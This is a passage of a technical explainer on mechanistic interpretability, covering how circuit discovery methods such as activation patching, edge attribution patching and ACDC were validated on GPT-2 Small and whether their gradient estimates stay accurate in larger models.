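# Whether circuit discovery methods stay reliable across model families and scales

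## What does a circuit discovery method do, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A circuit discovery method takes a trained model and one narrow behaviour, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. It returns a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims produces that behaviour. The explanation leaves out everything else, which is usually most of the model.

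Researchers developed most of these methods on small language models, especially GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI with about 117 million parameters. The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Models in wide use today are far larger than GPT-2 Small and differ from it in design. Whether the methods still work on them depends a good deal on what "work" means, which depends on what the methods measure.

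### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own.

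Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read from the residual stream and write back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

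Because the components only add to the stream, their contributions can be separated. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run independently and that their outputs sum. Researchers can therefore draw the whole model as a directed graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to a later one whenever the first node's output is part of the later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. The model has only 144 heads (12 layers of 12) and 12 MLP layers, but nearly every node feeds every later one, and each head has three separate inputs: queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and values, which determine what it copies. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. Researchers can also use single neurons as nodes, which makes the graph much larger.

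### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

The basic measurement is activation patching: replace a component's activation with its value from another run, and record how much the output changes. It needs two inputs, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a counterfactual one for which the answer should differ. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example from the documentation of an interpretability library, includes this pair:

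- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (answer: Mary)
- Counterfactual: the same sentence, except that Mary gives the bag (answer: John)

The two sentences have the same number of tokens and differ in exactly one. The metric is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To patch one attention head in GPT-2 Small:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store all the activations. The logit difference is 3.34.
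2. Run the model on the counterfactual input. The logit difference is −3.20, since "John" is now the better answer.
3. Run the counterfactual input again, but overwrite the chosen head's output with the stored clean value, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Rescale the result: subtract the counterfactual score from the patched score, and divide by the gap between the clean and counterfactual scores. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean answer in full.
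5. Do the same for each of the other 143 heads.

Suppose that patching one head moves the logit difference from −3.20 to −1.24 (an invented figure). The head's score is then 1.96 / 6.54, or 0.30. In practice, researchers average over many pairs. TransformerLens uses eight prompts, with mean logit differences of 3.55 and −3.55, and only a handful of the 144 heads turn out to matter much.

The rescaled score can give credit to a patch that only destroys information. With a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that removed all information about the names would bring the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" to zero, and so score about 0.5. Hanna and colleagues use a different counterfactual, in which a third name such as "Sally" replaces the second "John". The two original names then start with roughly equal logits, so a patch that only destroys information scores about zero.

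The choice of counterfactual also determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of pairing a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden. Patching between them will locate components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any that prepare the model to name a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. So a circuit "for" a task is, strictly, a circuit for the difference between two sets of prompts. Some earlier work added random noise to the clean prompt instead of using a second one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as matched prompts did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it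 never normally enters, and they recommend matched prompts.

The direction of patching also affects which components an experiment finds. The steps above put clean activations into the counterfactual run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting counterfactual activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the answer requires both A and B, breaking A removes the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but breaking A has no visible effect. Real models contain either-or arrangements, including back-up heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so patching in only one direction can miss a component that contributes substantially to the behaviour.

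All of this takes little compute for 144 heads. But each component needs its own forward pass (one complete run of the model), so the compute grows in proportion to the number of components, and each pass takes more compute in a bigger model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. The number of edges also grows with model size. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in Llama and Olmo models, reports that a circuit of 100,000 edges contains less than 7% of the edges in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Such a model therefore has more than 1.4 million edges, over forty times as many as GPT-2 Small.

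### Gradient estimates

Attribution patching is the usual way round the cost. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the metric as a straight-line function of each activation. The gradient gives the rate at which the metric m changes as an activation a changes. Multiply it by the distance the patch would move the activation, and the product estimates the patch's effect:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_counterfactual) · ∂m/∂a

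When a clean activation is patched into the counterfactual run, the gradient comes from the counterfactual run. If an activation were a single number, 1.0 on the counterfactual input and 3.0 on the clean one, and the gradient were 0.4, the estimate would be (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.4 = 0.8. Real activations are vectors, so the estimate is the sum of these products over all coordinates. For patches from counterfactual into clean, the gradient comes from the clean run.

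Attribution patching is faster because it uses the backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a speed-up that Nanda puts at 30,000-fold.

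The technique gives up exactness because it uses a straight line to approximate the true response to a patch, which is a curve. Nanda therefore offers it as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. Kramár and colleagues use it as a filter, ranking all the nodes by estimated effect and then applying exact patching from the top of the list down. An unimportant node with a high estimate does little harm, because exact patching will expose it. An important node with an estimate near zero is a worse problem, because researchers may never check it.

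*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turns the estimate into a complete discovery method by applying it to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from node u to node v as the change in u's output between the two inputs, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. It then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this reduces the computation from one forward pass per edge to a small constant number of passes, whatever the size of the graph. A variant by Hanna and colleagues, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, five in their experiments, so that a near-zero gradient at one end distorts the score less.

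Other methods learn a mask. They give every edge a weight between "keep" and "remove" and train these weights to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible.

### Ablation and faithfulness

After ranking the edges, researchers still have to test whether the top ones are enough to produce the behaviour. They ablate, or switch off, everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. There is more than one way to ablate a component.

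Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results noisy in practice. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and preserves whatever stays constant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Counterfactual ablation substitutes the component's output on the matched counterfactual input. The model does produce each substituted value on that input, but possibly no prompt would produce the resulting mixture of clean and counterfactual values.

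With counterfactual ablation the test runs as follows. The model receives the clean input. Edges inside the circuit carry their current values, and edges outside it carry values stored from the counterfactual run. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, usually the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. Take a full model with a logit difference of 3.0, an empty circuit at −1.0 and a candidate circuit at 2.0. Then f = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. The circuit recovers three quarters of the distance between a model with nothing left in it and the intact model. A bare ratio of circuit to model would have given 0.67, because it starts counting at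 zero and not at the point where this model actually ends up once everything is off.

The score f can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, as some attention heads in GPT-2 Small do on IOI. It also depends on the size of the circuit, since a circuit containing the whole model scores exactly 1 and explains nothing. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues instead compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components up to all of them, and compare methods by the resulting curve.

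### What "transfer" could mean

To say that a method transfers from GPT-2 Small to another model might be to say any of the following:

1. *Numerical accuracy.* In the new model, the method's estimates stay close to the results of exact patching.
2. *Faithfulness.* In the new model, the circuit that the method returns still reproduces the behaviour when everything else is off.
3. *Recurrence.* The new model performs the task with the same circuit as the old one.

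Numerical accuracy and faithfulness are properties of a method applied to a model, whereas recurrence, if it occurs, is a fact about the two models being compared. A flawless method would report different circuits wherever the models really differ, so it would be a mistake to count those differences against the method.

The numerical accuracy of a method's scores does not determine whether its circuit is faithful. A method needs to rank the right edges near the top, which it can do even when individual scores are far off. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP scores and exact patching scores on one small model, yet averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC, an automated search built on exact patching. Exact scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit either, because patching scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, while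 a faithfulness test removes thousands of edges together.

A method can find faithful circuits in two models even if the same circuit does not recur. TransformerLens describes two ways in which a transformer might do IOI. In one, a head collects all the names in the sentence, and an MLP layer then deletes the one that occurs twice. In the other, earlier heads detect the repeated name and stop a later head from attending to it, so the later head copies only the remaining name to the output. GPT-2 Small works in the second way. If another model worked in the first way, and EAP-IG returned a circuit with f = 0.9 in each, the method would have transferred well as judged by faithfulness. But one circuit would rely on an MLP layer to remove the wrong name and the other on attention heads, so the GPT-2 Small circuit would not describe the new model's mechanism.

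*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports results for EAP-IG on two tasks in each of six model families. On its patching measure, the circuits recovered at least 0.91 of the behaviour in all twelve cases. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that models of about a billion parameters with different architectures rely on different mechanisms for the same tasks, and warns that if this persists at 70 billion parameters and beyond, a circuit from one frontier model will not carry over to another. These findings are compatible, because a method can work on each model even when the models use different mechanisms.

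Recurrence is also the hardest of the three to test, partly because "the same circuit" needs a definition. The ninth head of layer nine in GPT-2 Small has no natural counterpart in a model with 32 layers, so researchers have to match components by function rather than position. A single model may also contain several circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of this non-uniqueness, in which two circuits in the same model are both faithful but share few edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC returned structurally different circuits for one copying task across four frequency bands of input, in Pythia models of five sizes, but the edges that looked specific to one band worked on the others with 81–97% efficiency. If two runs on one model can produce circuits this different, a difference between two models' circuits shows little until researchers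 compare it with the differences within each model.

### How model families differ, and why size matters

A model family is a set of models that share a design and a training recipe and differ mainly in size, such as Pythia, Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Some differences between families alter the graph itself. In GPT-2 each attention head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B four query heads share one set (grouped-query attention), so patching a key affects all four heads. Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP layer of each block in parallel, which removes the edges between them. Gemma 2 normalises the combined output of a layer's heads before adding it to the residual stream, so the heads' contributions are not strictly independent. Llama, Gemma and Qwen all use gated MLP layers, which multiply two signals together, while GPT-2 uses a plain MLP. Families also differ greatly in the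 kind and amount of their training data. Tokenizers, which split the text, differ too. A name that is one token in GPT-2 may be two in another model, which misaligns the matched sentences and can spoil an experiment. Mueller and colleagues had to restrict their IOI names to those that form a single token in every model they tested.

Transfer to larger models matters, Syed and colleagues point out, because these are the models people actually use, and their developers do not always find the failures before release. Small models also cannot do most of what anyone would want explained. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 Small completes 92% of IOI sentences correctly, more than the 71% of Llama 3.1 8B. But it scores 3% on easy grade-school science questions against Llama's 93%, and 0% on two-digit addition against Llama's 96%, so it has no addition circuit to check a method against.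 The inputs a method needs can also be harder to produce for the behaviours that larger models add. A template can generate thousands of matched pairs for IOI, but *Beyond Patching* notes that such pairs become substantially harder to build for natural text and for tasks that take several steps.

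## How were these methods validated on small models?

A circuit discovery method is easiest to check when the circuit is already known. Researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand in small language models and have built others into even smaller ones. Most early evidence for the methods comes from comparing their output with these known circuits.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect them directly, then for the heads that feed into those, and so on. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. This separates the head's direct effect on a later component from its effects through other heads.

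On their account, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three stages:

1. *Detecting the repeated name.* At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads produce the same signal by a longer route. Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
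2. *Suppressing it.* At the final word, four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") attend to the second "John" and pick up the signal. They change the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. *Copying the other name.* Three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two further classes bring the total to 26 heads. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues guess that this hedges against confident mistakes. Eight backup name mover heads take over the copying when the usual heads are missing. Ablating all three name movers reduced the circuit's logit difference by only 5%.

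Wang and colleagues also tested these roles without patching. To check whether a name mover copies names, they passed the vector for a name through the head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name, and looked for the name among the top five output tokens. It appeared more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They confirmed on sequences of random tokens that the duplicate token and induction heads attend to the positions expected from their roles.

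When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the 26-head circuit, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. That figure is a plain ratio, without the MIB benchmark's correction for an empty circuit. The test also left all the MLP layers running. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads cannot be the whole mechanism.

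A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness, so Wang and colleagues added a completeness test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would make the circuit and model differ most, they found some that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. GPT-2 Small evidently has ways of doing IOI that the circuit omits.

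### The greater-than and docstring circuits

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", after which GPT-2 Small favours end years above 32. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. The total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones is 81.7% in the full model and 72.7% in the circuit, a recovery of about 89%. In the reverse experiment, with counterfactual activations inside the circuit and normal ones outside it, this difference fell to −36.6%. The circuit complements the IOI one as a test case because MLP layers do the main computation.

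The third circuit commonly used as a reference predicts the next argument name, in the right order, in a Python docstring, the comment that documents a function. It was found in a four-layer attention-only transformer, which has no MLP layers and so is much less like a modern language model than even GPT-2 Small.

### ACDC, an automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts from the complete graph and deletes edges:

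1. Begin at the output and visit the nodes in reverse order, so that each node's turn comes after those of all the nodes it feeds.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time, starting with those from later layers. Replace the edge's activation with its value on the counterfactual input, keeping all earlier deletions in force.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities of the reduced model with those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ.
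4. Delete the edge permanently if the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise restore it.

If G is the full model, H the current subgraph and e the edge under test, the rule is to delete e when

D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.30 (invented figures). The method removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.32, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.40. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

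ACDC leaves earlier deletions in place when it tests each edge, so the order of the tests can affect the result. On one task, Conmy and colleagues had to change the order of the heads to get better circuits. They also built a toy transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, because the second could still produce the output, and then kept the second.

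Each test needs a forward pass, so a full run on GPT-2 Small takes about 32,000 forward passes over the whole set of prompts. One IOI run with 50 prompts took eight minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU, using a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

That eight-minute run returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the IOI circuit. On greater-than, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit found by hand. On IOI, ACDC found the negative name movers only at a much lower threshold, which also let in several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed.

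Conmy and colleagues used ROC curves to compare methods without fixing a threshold. They treated the circuit found by hand as correct, varied the threshold, and plotted the share of circuit edges that a method found against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for guessing. They compared their own method with two older pruning methods, subnetwork probing, which learns a mask, and HISP, which ranks components by a gradient estimate.

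| Method and setting | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence, counterfactual ablation | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, task metric, counterfactual ablation | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, zero ablation | 0.539 | 0.701 | 0.906 |
| Subnetwork probing, KL divergence, counterfactual ablation | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| HISP, KL divergence, counterfactual ablation | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |

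ACDC leads in its best setting, but on IOI and greater-than, changing its metric affects the score more than replacing ACDC with subnetwork probing. With logit difference as the metric instead of KL divergence, ACDC drops from first to last on IOI. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the method was not robust. They recommended KL divergence largely because it had worked best on these tasks, and someone applying ACDC to a new model would have no known circuit to use in choosing a metric the same way.

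### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC using the same three tasks, answer keys and kind of curve. EAP cannot use KL divergence because, when nothing has been ablated, the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for every edge. They therefore ran EAP with the task metrics, and ACDC with both the task metrics and KL divergence.

EAP had the largest AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had a larger one on the third. On the docstring task, discarding most of the edges with EAP and then running ACDC on the rest gave better results than EAP alone.

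A method can achieve a good AUC and still miss an entire stage of the circuit. When Syed and colleagues sorted the IOI edges by role, the edges from name movers had clearly non-zero scores, but those from S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads clustered around zero. Because of these low scores, EAP failed to recover all the S-inhibition heads when Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) kept only about 6% of the edges in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. Without S-inhibition heads, a circuit has no means of directing its name movers to the right name. EAP took four seconds and matched the hand-found circuit with an accuracy of 0.698, while edge pruning, a mask-learning method, reached 0.772 but took 49 minutes.

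### Models trained to contain a known circuit

When a method's result doesn't match a circuit found by hand, the hand-found circuit may be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model from a known circuit. Tracr, a compiler, turns a short program into transformer weights that carry it out. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models and recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. With counterfactual ablation and the task metric, however, the AUC on one of them was 0.200. Tracr models are also very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero.

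Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to implement a chosen circuit while keeping their weights closer to those of ordinary models. They assigned each component of the circuit to a head or MLP layer in a new transformer and left some heads unassigned. The training then combined three objectives:

- *Behaviour.* The transformer must give the right answers.
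- *Matching interventions.* Take two inputs, and overwrite one component's value on the first input with its value on the second. Do this both in the original circuit and in the corresponding part of the transformer. The outputs must agree.
- *Strictness.* Overwrite an unassigned component in the same way. The output must not change.

Earlier work had used the first two objectives without the third, the strictness objective. Gupta and colleagues found that this left unassigned components influencing the output, so the supposed circuit was not the real one. They added the strictness objective and trained their main models until the models passed every intervention test on held-out data. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 carry out small algorithms and one, with six layers of four heads each, does a simplified version of IOI.

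On the 16 main models, ACDC and a close variant of EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on edges was a close third. Plain EAP did poorly, although it had beaten ACDC on average when judged against the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. Small gradients would hurt EAP in particular, so part of the ranking may reflect how they made the models. On one model, however, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

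The trained models resemble natural ones in some respects. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plot, the weights are distributed much as in a model trained only on the task. The trained models are also closer than Tracr models to natural ones in how accuracy changes when the nodes that ACDC rejects are ablated. But each trained model performs a single algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the planted circuits may be "not entirely true", because some components outside them affect the output under zero ablation, though they regard zero ablation as unreliable.

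### How far the answer keys can be trusted

Both the hand-found circuits and the automated methods rely on activation patching. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the same kind of sentences. A high overlap therefore shows in part that two forms of patching agree, and a component that both miss does not lower the automated method's score. The results also depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports that with a symmetric replacement of names, a standard ranking by patching effect leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, while with the three-name sentences one of those heads ranks second.

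The same work still calls the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, because researchers established what the groups of heads do rather than only ranking them. That is a good reason to trust the list of heads, but not the edges, which the ROC curves score. Conmy and colleagues obtained most of their 1,041 IOI edges by joining every head in one class to every head in the next, and they warn that this set probably includes unnecessary edges and misses important ones.

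The docstring key is worse, because the researchers who found that circuit had no software for testing individual edges and the key's 37 edges were their best guess. When Conmy and colleagues ran the 37-edge circuit by itself, it typically scored a wrong argument name above the correct one, with a mean logit difference of −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. An ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58. A method judged by its overlap with the key would lose credit for finding that better-performing circuit.

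Overlap with the reference circuit can be a poor guide to faithfulness on IOI too. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced EAP-IG, found that both EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared most of their nodes with the reference circuits, yet the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They concluded that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness directly. Researchers have also found a faithful IOI circuit that contains none of the known heads.

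Researchers have also reused these few tasks heavily. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks, all in GPT-2 Small, and left out others that were too hard for the model. Gu and colleagues tested their method only on IOI in GPT-2 Small. *IBCircuit* (2026) focuses on GPT-2 with IOI and greater-than to allow comparison with earlier work, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checks another new method against the same two circuits. *CircuitKIT* uses IOI in GPT-2 Small to check its implementations of six algorithms, partly because all six fit comfortably in memory only at that scale. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they have given researchers many chances to develop methods that do well on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Descriptions of the IOI circuit have also entered the training data of language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply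 in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists particular heads, so an AI agent that appears to discover the circuit may be recalling it from training.

Gupta and colleagues answer much of this by presenting their benchmark as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that cannot find the known circuit in a tiny model will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art one. Small models could then rule out a method, though not prove it reliable. The argument holds only if the cause of the failure is also present in larger models. That is doubtful for plain EAP, because the tiny gradients that probably caused its poor result may come from the small models' unusual training.

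Two other failures matter more. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small model so that it could no longer do its task, which left no circuit to find. Subnetwork probing and HISP, when run with zero ablation, could still find subgraphs that partly imitated the original model, which suggests that these methods can return circuits that do not exist. ACDC's failure in the toy model with two interchangeable heads is also hard to dismiss as an artefact, because GPT-2 Small has the same kind of redundancy in its name movers and their backups. A method that keeps only one of two alternatives will give an incomplete account of any model that contains both.

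## Does the gradient shortcut stay accurate in larger models?

Patching every component of a large model exactly takes too much compute, so most circuit searches in large models begin with gradient estimates. Tests on small models showed that these estimates can find known circuits, but did not establish how close each estimate is to the exact patching effect or whether the error grows with model size. Researchers have since measured this error in models of up to 9 billion parameters and compared rankings of components in models of up to 12 billion. For single attention heads, the error depends more on the task and the choice of counterfactual than on the number of parameters. The evidence for whole layers gives less reason to trust the estimates.

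### Two ways a straight line can miss

Attribution patching computes the slope of the metric at the starting activation and assumes that this slope stays constant up to the patched value. Two examples in which the activation is a single number show how this assumption can fail.

Suppose the metric is M(a) = a + a²/2 and the patch moves a from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient estimate of the change is 1 × 2 = 2. The true change is M(2) − M(0) = 4, because the slope rises from 1 to 3 as a increases. The second derivative, or curvature, is 1 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × 1 × 2² = 2, which is exactly the estimate's error.

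Now let M(a) = min(a, 1), which equals a up to 1 and stays at 1 after that, and let the patch move a from 3 to 0. The true change in M is −1. The slope and curvature at 3 are both zero, so the estimate is zero with or without the second-order term. Averaging the slope along the whole path gives the correct change. The slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3, and 1/3 × (−3) = −1.

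Averaging the slope over a few points gives only an approximate result. If the slopes are taken at 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6, only one of the five is non-zero, and the estimate is −0.6.

### Saturation, cancellation and AtP*

Attention has flat stretches of this kind. A head uses the softmax function to turn its attention scores into weights that sum to one. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the weight on its position follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves the curve's input from 6 to −6 (invented figures). The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995, but the slope at the start is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −0.030, about a thirtieth of the actual change. In Pythia-12B, many of the important nodes that attribution patching ranked too low were keys and queries whose patches greatly changed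 the attention weights.

Their fix recomputes the softmax with the patched key or query, which gives the actual change in the attention weights. They then multiply this change by the gradient with respect to those weights, so the straight-line assumption applies only to the computation after the softmax. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

A second failure occurs when a node affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the true total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and re-estimating the effect each time. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives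 an estimate of 1.00. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates over all layers, so the node's score is no longer close to zero, but this requires one extra backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, such as patching nodes in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP* generally did better still. The advantage held up fairly well when they paired two unrelated passages of text, which disturbs far more of the model than swapping a name does. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

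They also devised a way to bound the effect of any node that AtP* has missed. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked nodes and compare the average result with and without a given node in the subset. They then use a statistical test to convert the difference into an upper limit on that node's effect. The procedure assumes that the effects of different nodes are roughly additive, which is doubtful where one component backs up another.

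This is good evidence that the ranking of components stays useful as Pythia models grow. Kramár and colleagues compared only ranks, so it does not show whether the sizes of the estimates stay accurate. They expected the results to carry over to other model families but could not rule out different behaviour. They were less confident about coarse components such as whole layers, where a patch makes a bigger change.

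### Averaging gradients along the path

EAP-IG handles flat stretches by averaging gradients at points between the two prompts, as in the min(a, 1) example. Hanna and colleagues get these points by blending the two prompts' token embeddings and running the model on each blend.

On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the heads that EAP selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, and when Hanna and colleagues pruned them, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were left empty. EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the task requires.

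On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness of EAP circuits levelled off at about 0.6, and so did that of circuits from EAP-IG, which averages gradients. Circuits built from exact patching scores passed 0.8.

One possible reason is that EAP-IG estimates a slightly different quantity from the one exact patching measures. Blending the prompts changes every activation in the model at once, whereas exact patching changes one and leaves the rest at their clean values. To approximate a single head's effect, EAP-IG would have to average gradients along a path where only that head's output changes. With enough steps, this per-head version recovers the exact effect, but it needs separate passes for every head. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

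### Attention that compensates

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) describes another way for an important attention score to get a near-zero gradient. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions, and the values it copies from them are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the first attention score is ablated, the softmax shifts the weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both scores are ablated and the weight moves to the third position.

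The gradient has the same blind spot. Write a_j for the attention score of position j, s_j for its weight, and g_j for the rate at which the model's output z changes with that weight. Then

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

If the positions that hold nearly all the weight contribute equally, the differences between their g values are zero, and the remaining terms have tiny weights. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset.

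The gradient estimate misses the effect of changing both scores together. Unlike saturation, this is not an approximation error, because the estimate is right about changing the first score alone, where exact patching also gives zero.

Edin and colleagues designed their method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), to estimate the joint effect. It keeps the EAP formula but alters the backward pass in three places:

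- *Softmax.* GIM recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which makes them more even. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The product of the first and third weights, which multiplies the one surviving difference in the formula, grows about sixfold.
- *Normalisation.* Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing one component amplifies the others. GIM treats the divisor as fixed.
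- *Products.* Take a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, both computed from the same input, 3. Their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such products.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is crude. If a component acts mainly through the key and hardly through the query, there is no double counting to correct.

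### Relevance patching

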